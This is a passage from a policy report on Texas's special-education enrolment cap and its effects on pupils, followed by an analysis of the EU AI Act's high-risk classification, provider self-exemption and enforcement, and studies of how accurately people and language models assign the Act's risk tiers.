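That assumption is doubtful, because pupils outside special education did worse too. Full exposure lowered their college enrolment by 0.9 percentage points, but their chance of being in special education in ninth grade by only 0.7 points. Even if every pupil who lost a place had missed college as a result, that would not quite account for the fall in enrolment. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, but Ballis and Heath also suspect that classes suffered when they lost the aides and other resources that special education had brought in. If so, the loss of these classroom resources may also have caused some of the harm to pupils with disabilities.

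Graduation rules are another possible explanation. Pupils in special education could graduate without passing the state's exit exam, and those who lost their places generally could not. Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas’ illegal special education cap* points out that removal did not seem to lower test scores or attendance, though one would expect both to fall if pupils were learning less. The evidence on scores is weak, however, because the data left out pupils who took modified tests.

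Ballis and Heath accept that the exam may have contributed to the decline in graduation but doubt that it explains all of it. Graduation fell most among pupils who would probably have taken the exam anyway. For pupils who had taken ordinary state tests in fourth grade, they calculate that the exam could account for the whole decline only if 56 per cent of those removed from special education failed it, and they put the usual failure rate at 29 per cent. But in their data, about 40 per cent of such pupils who took the maths exam never passed it, so the exam could explain more of the decline than they suggest.

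Their comparison of districts is better evidence that the exam was not the main cause. In districts that had greatly expanded Section 504 support, the share of pupils taking the exam rose by 6.7 points, but graduation fell by only 0.3. In other districts, exam-taking rose by 2.3 points and graduation fell by 2.6. The districts may have differed in other ways, but this pattern suggests that cheaper support protected some of the pupils who lost their places. Ballis and Heath also argue that wealthy districts protected their pupils, but the evidence is poor. The estimated fall in graduation was larger in wealthy districts (3.9 points, compared with 2.2), and it failed to reach statistical significance only because the sample was so small.

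A later study, *Sibling Spillovers and Special Education Access* (Ballis, Dieckmann and Rosa, 2025), suggests that the limit also changed how parents divided their time and money between their children. It examined pupils who were not in special education but had a brother or sister who was. When the child in special education was fully exposed to the target, that child's chance of finishing high school fell by 3.1 percentage points. The sibling's chance of finishing high school rose by 1.9 points, and their chance of enrolling in college rose by 1.7 points.

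The researchers think parents shifted resources towards the sibling. The gains were larger in richer families, and siblings became more likely to attend better schools. Siblings far apart in age also gained, which makes it less likely that the gains came from the children's direct influence on each other. If this explanation is right, the removed child was harmed partly by losing attention at home, as well as support at school. An estimate of the limit's net harm should also subtract the siblings' gains. Per child, these gains were smaller than the removed children's losses for high school, but may have been as large for college.

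### A separate limit on Black over-representation

The same scorecard limited the share of special education pupils who were Black or Hispanic. According to *The Effects of Disproportionality Among Minority Students in Special Education* (Heath and Ballis, 2019), neither group's share could exceed its share of all the district's pupils by more than one percentage point. If 20 per cent of a district's pupils were Black, for example, no more than 21 per cent of its special education pupils could be.

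Ballis and Heath, in *Direct and Spillover Effects of Limiting Minority Student Access to Special Education*, found that Black pupils did slightly better under pressure from this limit. Their Brookings summary of both studies, *Special education*, reports that Black pupils already in special education became 5.5 per cent more likely to lose their places. They became 2 per cent more likely to finish high school and 4.6 per cent more likely to enrol in college. The researchers found no similar effect from the limit on Hispanic pupils.

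Their explanation is that districts with too many Black pupils in special education had misplaced some of them. A needless placement can harm a child if teachers expect less of them or teach them apart from their classmates. The overall target pushed districts to cut placements whether or not those placements were sound. So over-tiering probably harmed some children in Texas at the same time as under-tiering harmed others. The result also makes the exit exam a less convincing explanation for the harm elsewhere, because Black pupils who left special education also faced the stricter graduation rules, yet their graduation rate rose.

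Removal from special education probably cannot account for the whole gain in graduation. Based on the 2021 paper's averages for Black and Hispanic pupils with milder conditions, the limit caused roughly 15 extra removals and 14 extra graduates per 1,000 Black pupils in special education. If removal alone explained the gain, nearly every extra removal would have had to produce an extra graduate. Black pupils outside special education also did better under the limit, so districts may have made other changes besides those to placements.

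The researchers caution against using the result to argue for quotas and recommend better evaluations. A limit on one group's share cannot show which of its members a school has misplaced. Federal rules also penalise schools for racial disparities. According to The Hechinger Report, some researchers say this has made some schools reluctant to identify more Black children for special education, whatever their needs.

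It is also unclear whether schools place too many Black pupils in special education overall. Black pupils are about one and a half times as likely as White pupils to receive it, but several studies have found them less likely to receive it than White pupils with similar achievement and family backgrounds. *A Critical Appraisal of the Evidence on Racial Disproportionality in Special Education* (2025) questions the data and statistical adjustments behind those studies. Schools could be overlooking many Black children who need help and also placing many who do not need it.

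### The right to an evaluation outside the tiers

Federal law gives parents a way around the gates that Texan districts built. Musgrove (2011), in *A Response to Intervention (RTI) Process Cannot Be Used to Delay-Deny*, told state officials that schools may not use tiered support to delay or deny an evaluation for a child who may have a disability. Musgrove, who then directed the federal special education office, described how the process works:

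1. A parent can ask for an evaluation at any time, whichever tier the child is in.
2. If the district agrees that the child may have a disability, it must ask for the parent's consent within a reasonable time. It then has 60 days to complete the evaluation, unless the state sets a different deadline.
3. If the district refuses, it must explain its reasons in writing and describe the information it used. It cannot refuse because the child has not gone through the tiers.
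4. The parent can challenge a refusal at a formal hearing or through a complaint to the state.

A child can continue to receive tiered help while waiting for an evaluation. In the trial of delayed support, pupils in the waiting group could move up after eight weeks. But one Texas family told investigators that their child had waited three and a half years for an evaluation while getting ten minutes of extra help a day. The school then evaluated the child and found that they qualified for special education.

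The department had already explained the relationship between tiers and evaluations in letters between 2007 and 2010, but it still had to enforce the rule in Texas in 2018. The confusion is partly understandable because schools can use a child's response to teaching to identify a learning disability, and teachers could easily conclude that the child had to complete every tier first. Investigators found that this belief was common in Texas, even though the state agency's written guidance was correct. The scorecard also gave districts a reason not to correct the mistake.

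Parents can use this right only if they know about it. Before her son started kindergarten, a mother in Humble, near Houston, took his medical records to the school and asked for help. She did not know she had to request an evaluation formally, and the school did not offer one. When she made a formal request that autumn, the school declined and suggested Section 504 instead. Other parents told investigators they thought they had requested a special education evaluation, but the school had only checked their child's progress in tiered support.

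Language barriers can make the process even harder. The Chronicle found that the gap between English learners' share of all pupils and their share of special education tripled under the target, and a bilingual psychologist blamed the extra steps parents had to take. A right to request an evaluation can therefore help find children whom schools missed and still favour well-informed families, as private IQ tests did in Florida. Complaint routes in AI law have a similar weakness if people harmed by a system do not know that it played a part.

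Texas addressed part of this problem in 2017 by requiring schools to tell parents when a child starts receiving tiered help, what the help is and how long it should last. Parents can also see the records and use them as evidence if the help is not working and they want a full evaluation.

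## The EU AI Act's high-risk category and its exemptions

In Texas, the school districts that paid for special education also decided which children to evaluate for it. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, the company that develops an AI system (the "provider") decides whether the system is high-risk and bears most of the extra duties if it is. Authorities can correct a wrong classification, but they usually need a reason to suspect it first. Nobody knows how often providers will misclassify their systems, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

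### Two routes into the high-risk tier

A system can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. One covers products that EU law already regulates. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 6*, a system is high-risk on this route if it meets both of these conditions:

- The system is a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product.
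- That law requires an independent body to check the product before it goes on sale, a process called third-party conformity assessment.

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the laws on lifts, toys and vehicles as examples. A component can qualify as a safety component even if safety is not its purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) describes software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software may qualify because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

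The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its particular use is on the list. The four listed uses in education are deciding admissions and course assignments, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules that include a threshold for the computing power used in training.

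The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, three months after the legal deadline. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

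Under the draft, classification depends on the purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider therefore has a lot of influence over the result, but not complete control. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid the high-risk category if the advertising promotes those uses. A general-purpose system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything also counts as high-risk, particularly if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

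### Four grounds for exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a system with a listed use is not high-risk. The reasoning is that some of these systems do minor jobs and have no real influence on decisions. The provider needs to meet only one of four conditions.

| Ground | Example that the Commission would exempt | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Ranking the applications or labelling some as more useful |
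| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Noticing that a teacher has suddenly marked similar work lower | Changing the marks without proper human review |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal rules relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

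The Commission wants providers to interpret these grounds narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. But it also says that a system meeting one of them needs no separate assessment of how dangerous it is, even though some risks may remain. The exemption therefore screens systems by type of task, which is a quick proxy for harm, much as a one-minute reading test is a quick proxy for reading ability.

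Two limits apply whichever ground the provider chooses. First, a system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. Predicting how people will behave is profiling, but grouping them by age or height is not necessarily. Second, if the parts of a system together influence a decision about an individual, the Commission assesses them as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by selling each part separately.

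### Software that sorts pupils into reading tiers

Suppose a company sells software to primary schools. The software uses each pupil's reading scores, attendance and earlier results to estimate the chance of reading failure, and recommends Tier 1, 2 or 3. A teacher confirms or changes the recommendation. The company declares the product not high-risk, saying that it merely prepares the teacher's decision.

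The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly by their ability to infer from inputs how to produce outputs. Software that learned to predict reading failure from past pupils' records fits that definition. A spreadsheet that flags every child who reads 18 words or fewer in a minute probably does not, so it would fall outside the Act even if it missed just as many struggling readers.

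The closest entry on the list is assessing the appropriate level of education that a person will receive. The European Commission interprets this entry broadly. It includes systems that recommend extra reading and writing support for a pupil with dyslexia, and it gives as a high-risk example software that recommends placements and levels of support for pupils with special educational needs. The company's software does much the same job, although the match is not exact because many pupils in Tier 2 have no such diagnosis. The Commission's interpretation also weakens an objection the company could raise, that a reading tier is not a level of education because all the pupils stay in the same class.

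The company might instead compare its product to the learning tools that the Commission leaves outside the high-risk tier, such as tutoring programs and dashboards that show teachers their pupils' progress. The Commission discusses those tools under a different entry, on evaluating learning outcomes, where it distinguishes everyday feedback from grades that affect a pupil's future. A tool can fall outside that entry and still be high-risk because it is used to decide what support a pupil receives.

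The claim that the software is preparatory also fails because, according to the Commission, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays too decisive a role. "Tier 1" next to a child's name is a specific recommendation, even if the teacher can overrule it. The Commission notes that teachers can override placement software in general, but it still considers such software high-risk because it could misclassify students and damage their opportunities to learn.

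Even if the software were preparatory, it would be high-risk because it profiles pupils, using their personal data to predict how well they will read. This reason is firmer because the Act itself bars systems that profile people from the exemption, while the strict reading of "preparatory" comes from a non-binding draft.

Other products for the same school would not be classed as high-risk. The Commission would exempt a tool that suggests questions for a teacher to ask when assessing a pupil, and one that only calculates an average from existing marks. An app that listens to children read and gives feedback only to them would not be on the list of high-risk uses.

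The draft is less consistent about software that checks a human's judgment. The reading company could redesign its product so that the teacher chooses a tier first and the software then comments on the choice. Under the Commission's general rule, this would not count as improving a completed activity if the comments could change what support a child gets. Yet the Commission would exempt software that analyses a student's typing during an exam and reports that it is consistent with cheating, because the exam supervisor already suspected the student. That software evaluates one student's behaviour, which looks like profiling. If the final guidelines keep this example, companies that sort pupils could cite it.

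### What disappears after a wrong answer

Suppose nobody challenges the company's declaration, and the software was trained on teachers' past decisions, which missed many struggling readers who spoke another language at home. The software would then miss similar children in every school that buys it.

Once a provider uses the exemption, the main high-risk duties no longer apply to the provider or to the deployer (the organisation using the system, here the school). The table shows what each duty would have required and whether it would probably have revealed the missed readers.

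| Duty that falls away | What it would have required | Would it have exposed the missed readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The company looks for ways the software could harm pupils and tests for them | Probably, if the company tested for under-tiering |
| Data quality | The company checks its training data for gaps and bias | Very likely, because the data recorded teachers' choices rather than pupils' needs |
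| Human oversight | Teachers can understand, question and override the recommendations | Sometimes, but each teacher sees only a few cases |
| Conformity assessment | The company checks before sale that the system meets the requirements | Only if the company had done the other checks well |
| Deployers' duties | The school monitors the software, reports problems and tells families that it is in use | Likely, if the school compared the tiers with later reading results |
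| Serious-incident reporting | The company reports serious harm and breaches of fundamental rights | Only if someone had already found a pattern of discrimination |

The check on data quality would probably have worked best, because it addresses the cause before any child is affected. The school could have caught the problem later through its monitoring. As in the Florida reading studies, a year-end test would show which pupils had struggled after the software left them in Tier 1.

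Conformity assessment would have added less than its name suggests, because a company selling education software assesses its own product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, notes that among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. A company that had classified its software correctly but tested only overall accuracy might still have missed the failure among children who spoke another language at home.

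Without the high-risk duties, data protection law still applies to the pupils' records, and the company can still test its software voluntarily. But the AI Act would no longer require the school to tell families that software had helped choose their child's tier. Parents whose child stayed in Tier 1 might blame the teacher or assume the child was doing well.

### How the mistake could come to light

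A provider that claims an exemption must still write down its reasons before selling the system. The Commission says the document should explain the system's purpose, why its use is on the list, which ground for exemption applies, and why the system does not profile people. The reading company would have difficulty explaining the last item, because its product predicts how individual children will read. However, authorities see the document only if they request it.

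The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database under Article 49. The Commission had proposed abolishing this requirement, but the European Parliament and Council kept it, describing registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They did remove two items from the form, a summary of the reasons for the exemption and a list of the countries where the system is on sale. Someone who looks up the reading software will therefore see its purpose and the ground the company relies on, but not the argument behind it. National authorities can still request the full document, but they may find it harder to tell which registered systems are in use in their own country.

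The provider has to write the assessment and register the product only if it accepts that its system has a listed use. If the reading company claims that its software is an ordinary learning tool with no listed use, it does not have to do either. That claim would be just as wrong, but it would leave no record to check. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has more reason to deny that its system has a listed use than to claim an exemption.

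Article 80 sets out how national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, deal with wrongly claimed exemptions:

1. In the wording that activeMind.legal's *Article 80* reproduces, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it.
2. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority must promptly require the provider to bring it into line with the rules.
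3. If the system is also in use in other countries, the authority informs them and the Commission, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 80*.
4. If the provider does not act, the authority can impose provisional measures and fines.

The need for a "sufficient reason" limits which systems are examined, much as nomination limits which children are assessed for gifted education. Anyone can complain to the authority under Article 85, but parents are unlikely to complain about software they have not heard of. Schools are in a better position, and the Commission encourages buyers to check the database for exemptions. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the authority. An equality body that noticed how few bilingual children were receiving reading support could use this power if it knew that software was involved.

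The Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a large AI developer sold the reading software, a national authority that suspected a mistake would have to refer it to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. A small company using another developer's model would remain under national supervision.

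### The incentive to classify downwards

Providers save money by choosing the lower tier. Let K be the cost of meeting the high-risk duties, q the probability that an authority discovers a wrong exemption, and F the fines and lost business that follow discovery. A provider that classifies its system correctly pays K. A provider that wrongly claims an exemption pays nothing unless an authority discovers it, and then pays K + F. Leaving conscience aside, the wrong exemption is cheaper on average when

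q × (K + F) < K

which gives:

q < K / (K + F).

Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two limits, while small and medium-sized ones face the lower. The Act's highest fines are for prohibited uses of AI, and the law firm Gowling WLG puts these at 7 per cent of turnover.

Suppose the reading company has a turnover of €2 million and would have to spend €100,000 on the high-risk duties. The largest possible fine for wrongly claiming the exemption is €60,000. If the company would have to pay that fine and still spend the €100,000 once discovered, wrongly claiming the exemption would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above 62.5 per cent. If it would also lose contracts worth €300,000 in profit, the threshold would fall to about 22 per cent.

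An honest mistake costs a provider even less. The Commission says that authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to circumvent the rules. That intent is hard to prove when the provider has a plausible written argument. If the provider corrects the mistake when asked, F may be close to zero. It then pays at most what it would have paid at the start, and it pays later. The written assessment can therefore protect a provider that exaggerates its case as well as one that makes an honest mistake.

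Other pressures discourage under-tiering. Adding safeguards to a finished product may cost more than building them in, and some schools may prefer to buy from a company that has accepted the high-risk duties. The Omnibus also lets small companies simplify their technical documentation and the way they meet some quality-management requirements. If this cut the reading company's costs to €50,000, the chance of discovery needed to deter it from under-tiering would fall from 22 per cent to about 12 per cent. Reducing the cost of the higher tier can therefore reduce under-tiering even without more inspections.

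### Later dates and older products

The Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and has been in force since 27 July. It postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in the products covered by Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

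The procedure for correcting wrong exemptions kept its original start date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* gives as 2 August 2026. For now it has little to correct, because the classification rules do not apply until December 2027.

Many existing systems will stay outside the high-risk rules after the duties begin, because a system already on the market by then is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. The European Parliament and Council explain that selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore release its reading software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private schools without meeting the new duties. This is less attractive for software that needs frequent improvement, since a significant design change would end the exemption.

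Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. State schools probably count as public authorities, so the deadline would apply to their software. But a child who started school at six in autumn 2027 would be about nine by then, whereas researchers in the American trial of reading support considered an eight-week wait long enough to study.

The Omnibus also changed when AI in regulated products counts as high-risk. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience is no longer a safety component if its function is unrelated to safety. Software whose failure would endanger people still is, so the gas-appliance example should remain high-risk. AI in machinery moves to separate machinery rules, which the Commission must update by August 2028 to give a consistent level of protection.

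### Too many exemptions or too many high-risk systems

Critics of self-classification argue that it gives the decision to the party with the most to gain from a low tier. Defenders can reply that checking every system before sale would take far more inspectors than authorities have, and that the Act limits abuse by requiring providers to record and register exemptions and by exposing them to fines for evading the rules. The Act also denies the exemption to systems that profile people. This removes much of the providers' discretion in the cases that matter most, since software that makes decisions about people usually evaluates them. The reading company's exemption fails for this reason, however the company defines "preparatory".

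This reply is convincing about what the law says but weaker on enforcement. A clear rule deters few companies if nobody checks compliance, and even honest providers may misread the categories, an error that researchers have begun to measure. Authorities could cheaply improve enforcement by examining a random sample of registered exemptions without waiting for complaints. If one in ten exemptions were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain three wrong ones on average, and the chance of finding none would be only about 4 per cent. The results would also give a rough estimate of how common the mistake was, but they would not reveal companies that had avoided registration by denying that their product was on the list.

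The opposite criticism is that the list covers harmless systems. One high-risk example in the Commission's draft is software that assigns children to public schools using their home address, the catchment area, the number of free places and whether a sibling already attends. The Commission treats this as profiling, so the provider cannot claim an exemption. Yet the software may do little more than apply a council's published rules, and the Commission accepts in the same draft that simple sorting by personal characteristics is not necessarily profiling. Gowling WLG warns that putting a system in too high a tier adds unnecessary cost, slows innovation and may cause a company to miss its market. Schools would also be worse off if a useful product disappeared and they went back to a spreadsheet that made the same mistakes but fell outside the Act.

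The Commission answers that high-risk systems remain legal, that the list covers only a limited set of uses, and that the exemption exists to remove minor tasks. Software that assigns school places can also do harm, because one mistake in its rules could send hundreds of children to the wrong school. That justifies some checks, but not necessarily the same duties as for a system that interprets children's psychological reports. The Act offers little in between, because a system with a listed use is subject either to the high-risk duties or, if it qualifies for an exemption, to little more than a requirement to record and register the exemption.

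Tighter definitions could reduce both kinds of error. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, asked the Commission to avoid overly broad or narrow readings of the list and to clarify the exemption. In the education examples, the Commission would need to explain why assigning a school by address is profiling but analysing a suspected cheat's typing is not.

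The Commission may also add or modify grounds for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that systems with listed uses are harmless, and it must delete a ground if similar evidence shows that people need more protection. Evidence for adding grounds will be easier to collect, because providers in the high-risk tier have to test and monitor their systems, and those with harmless products will have records to prove it. Evidence for deleting a ground has to come from exempted systems, whose providers have no duty to report serious incidents.

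## How accurately people and language models assign the EU categories

A provider that is not trying to avoid the high-risk duties can still put its system in the wrong tier, because the law is ambiguous or whoever classifies the system lacks facts about it. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues found in *Tough Decisions?* (2023) that people who work in AI misplaced about a third of the systems that the draft AI Act itself covered. In tests, language models have missed few high-risk systems but put many harmless ones in too high a tier. These tests were probably easier than real classification. None of these studies compares the assigned tiers with harm that the systems later caused.

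### Mistakes on the easy cases

Hanif and colleagues asked 16 people, seven of them with a legal background, to sort short descriptions of eight AI systems into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk (which mainly requires openness about the use of AI) and minimal-risk. They used the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. The draft covered four of the systems: a spam filter, a chatbot, software that recognises patients' emotions, and remote biometric identification of political protesters. The other four came from published discussions of hard cases. Each person classified four systems unaided, then the other four with a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a tier.

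Only the easy systems had an agreed answer. Participants classified them correctly 21 times out of 32 (65.6 per cent) without the tree and 23 times (71.9 per cent) with it. Without the tree, participants with a legal background got 10 of 14 right and the others got 11 of 18. Each group got one more right with the tree, but practice could explain this because everyone used the tree second.

The researchers do not say how many errors rated a system too low or too high, but the interviews contain examples of both. The answer key listed the emotion-recognition software as high-risk, but nearly half of those who used the tree on it called it limited-risk because they thought a system meant to help patients would not seriously breach anyone's rights. In the other direction, several participants with expertise in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

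Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account of the experiment in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. They also measure how far participants agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A value below 0.67 is too low for even tentative conclusions.

| | Agreement without the tree | Agreement with the tree |
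|---|---|---|
| Easy systems | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Hard systems | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The tree reduced agreement on the hard systems almost to chance. One likely reason is that its first question asked whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights and Union values, and people who answered differently went down different branches. One of the hard systems was a device that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and should be prohibited, while others thought it would help drivers and employers and called it high-risk.

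The EU changed the list of high-risk uses before adopting the Act, so the error rate might be different under the final text. More legal training would probably not remove the disagreement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training judged whether documents describing AI systems complied with the Act. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651, and three of them gave the same credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. Judging compliance is different from choosing a tier, but both require applying the Act's general terms to a particular product.

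### Where practitioners hesitate

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how people apply the final Act at work. They built an online decision tree and tested it with 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified a system from their own work while at least two researchers watched by screen share. The systems included software that detects fights on trains and a chatbot for cybersecurity questions. The other 67 used the tool alone, and the researchers recorded their clicks and gave them a questionnaire.

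The table follows the order of the tool's questions.

| What the user had to decide | Where users had trouble |
|---|---|
| Does the Act apply, or does an exclusion such as military use remove the system from its scope? | None reported, and users found the answer useful for planning products |
| Is this an AI system, or software that only follows fixed rules? | Users often could not tell whether their system met the definition |
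| Is the system intended for a prohibited practice? | Several considered how someone might misuse it instead of its intended use |
| Does EU product law require an outside body to assess the system, or a product in which it is a safety component? | This was the most common difficulty |
| Does the system have a listed high-risk use, does an exemption apply, and does it profile people? | No particular difficulty reported |
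| Does it interact directly with people, generate synthetic content, or recognise emotions or biometric categories? | Users were unsure what counted as direct interaction or synthetic content |

The question about product law was hard because answering it can require detailed knowledge of about 20 other laws. "Safety component" also has different meanings in different laws, so an engineer who knows the definition in the machinery rules may apply it to the AI Act and misclassify a system. The 2026 Omnibus has since narrowed the term in the AI Act, which may settle some cases. Users also struggled to classify unfinished systems and systems with many possible uses, because the tier depends on the intended purpose.

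Definitions and worked examples were the most popular forms of help, while links to the text of the law were the least useful. Only 6 of the 67 unobserved users clicked to find an expert's contact details, yet access to an expert received the highest typical rating in the questionnaire. Most people apparently didn't need an expert, but those who did valued the option highly. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, which the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly provide.

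The study measured confidence and behaviour, but not accuracy. The researchers saw some of the observed users misclassify systems, but they gave no count and had no answer key for the 78 classifications. Half of the observed users who answered a follow-up survey said they felt confident using the tool on their own. Among the unobserved users, 21 of 67 reported difficulty with a particular question. The other 46 may have found the questions easy or misread some without realising it. Similarly, the first-grade teachers in Massachusetts endorsed reading screens that missed many struggling pupils.

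The study also had no comparison group without the extra help, so it cannot show that definitions and examples made the answers more accurate. The participants all worked for one large company, and a small firm might have fewer people to ask. However, the researchers deliberately had each person work without the company's central experts.

### Systems that reviewers could not place

Even specialists in the Act find some systems hard to classify. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to classify 106 systems that companies might use in departments such as marketing, personnel and production (*AI Act*, 2023). Its reviewers used the drafts then under negotiation. They judged 19 systems high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, too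 wide a range for an authority to plan how many inspectors it needs.

The drafts were much clearer for some departments than for others. Nine of the ten personnel systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Often the law itself was unclear. For instance, software that predicts when a machine will need repair is often not part of that machine, so the reviewers could not tell whether it was a safety component. They also could not tell whether a system whose failure would be dangerous still counted as a safety component if a backup would prevent the harm.

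appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a later study that used the final Act, covers 628 German AI start-ups. Reviewers could not place 69 of them (11 per cent) in a category. The two studies looked at different kinds of systems and used different methods, so this result is not good evidence that the law has become clearer.

Many of the 69 were unclear because facts were missing. One start-up sold software that monitors batteries, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. Another tracked people's movements on video, but its description left out whether it could identify them. The reviewers had only summaries of public descriptions, mostly from company websites. A provider would know whether its own software identifies people, so it should face fewer such cases. But a school or regulator that uses a company's website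 to check its claim would have the same difficulty as the reviewers.

Of the 559 start-ups that the reviewers could classify, 142 (25.4 per cent) had at least one high-risk product. The institute contrasts this with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. But the Commission's figure is a share of applications, while the institute classified each company by its riskiest product, and the start-ups had about four products each. If every product had an independent 7 per cent chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of companies with four products would have at least one high-risk product. Because a company's products tend to resemble each other, the share of products that are high-risk is probably above 7 per cent, but the study does not refute the Commission's estimate.

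### Language models as classifiers

The start-up study also tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team gave each product description to all five and took the most common answer. Two human reviewers then checked the result and corrected it where they disagreed. The table compares the models' answers with the final classifications.

| Final classification | Models chose high-risk | Models chose transparency duties | Models chose low-risk |
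|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties only | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models were right in 89.6 per cent of cases. For the high-risk tier, their sensitivity was 100 per cent and their specificity 87 per cent. They wrongly labelled 55 start-ups as high-risk, which was more than a quarter of all the start-ups they placed in that tier.

The perfect sensitivity should be read with caution because the reviewers saw the models' answers before making their own decisions. Of their 58 corrections, all but one moved a start-up to a lower risk category. If the models had wrongly cleared a high-risk product, the table would show the mistake only if a reviewer had overruled them. The team had also refined its instructions to the models after seeing which kinds of products they got wrong, and it left out the 69 unclear start-ups, so the models would probably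 do worse on new or harder cases.

The reviewers did not consider whether a product qualified for an exemption, so some of the 142 start-ups may not have high-risk duties. When the models' votes were tied, the team chose the lower tier. A regulator that wanted to escalate any system with more than a 5 per cent chance of being high-risk would choose the higher one.

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) fixed the correct tier for each scenario in advance, avoiding the problem of reviewers seeing the answers first. They gave Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model, relevant passages of the Act and tested it on 339 invented scenarios. Recall in their results is the same as sensitivity, and precision is the share of systems placed in a tier that belong there.

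| Correct tier | Scenarios | Recall | Missed per 100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.89 | 11 | 0.86 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.88 | 12 | 0.82 |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 0.88 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 0.29 | 71 | 0.97 |

The model gave the wrong label to 12 of every 100 high-risk systems. Some of these errors may have put systems in too high a tier, because the model wrongly labelled about ten scenarios as prohibited, and the published figures do not show which tiers those scenarios belonged to. The model put 71 of every 100 minimal-risk systems in too high a tier, mostly limited-risk. The benchmark's definitions may have contributed, since they base the limited-risk tier partly on an article about data quality that applies to high-risk systems.

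The precision of 0.82 also depends on the share of scenarios that were high-risk, which was a quarter. If a regulator used the model on 1,000 systems, of which 100 were high-risk, and the model made errors at the same rates, it would catch 88 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 60 others. Precision would then fall to about 0.59.

Real systems may be harder to classify than these scenarios. Davvetas and colleagues created them by giving another language model the relevant legal text and asking for examples that fitted each tier. The descriptions therefore often contain the features that determine the tier. One describes a hidden-audio system that influences shoppers "without their conscious awareness", which closely matches the Act's ban on subliminal techniques. A real company would be more likely to advertise such a system as personalised sound for shops.

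Some of the labels are doubtful too. One scenario, for example, describes a system that manipulates social media to influence how people vote, which could be either high-risk or prohibited. Legal experts had not validated the set, and the researchers say this is needed. They present the test as a demonstration of the benchmark. A small model's score is also a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

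A newer test used stronger models and questions written or reviewed by experts, but it did not measure how often the models chose the right tier. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialist assistants and three general-purpose systems, two of which used GPT-5.5, on 110 open-ended questions about the Act. Only two of the specialist assistants consistently did better than the general-purpose systems, so a company cannot assume that a specialist tool will give more reliable advice.

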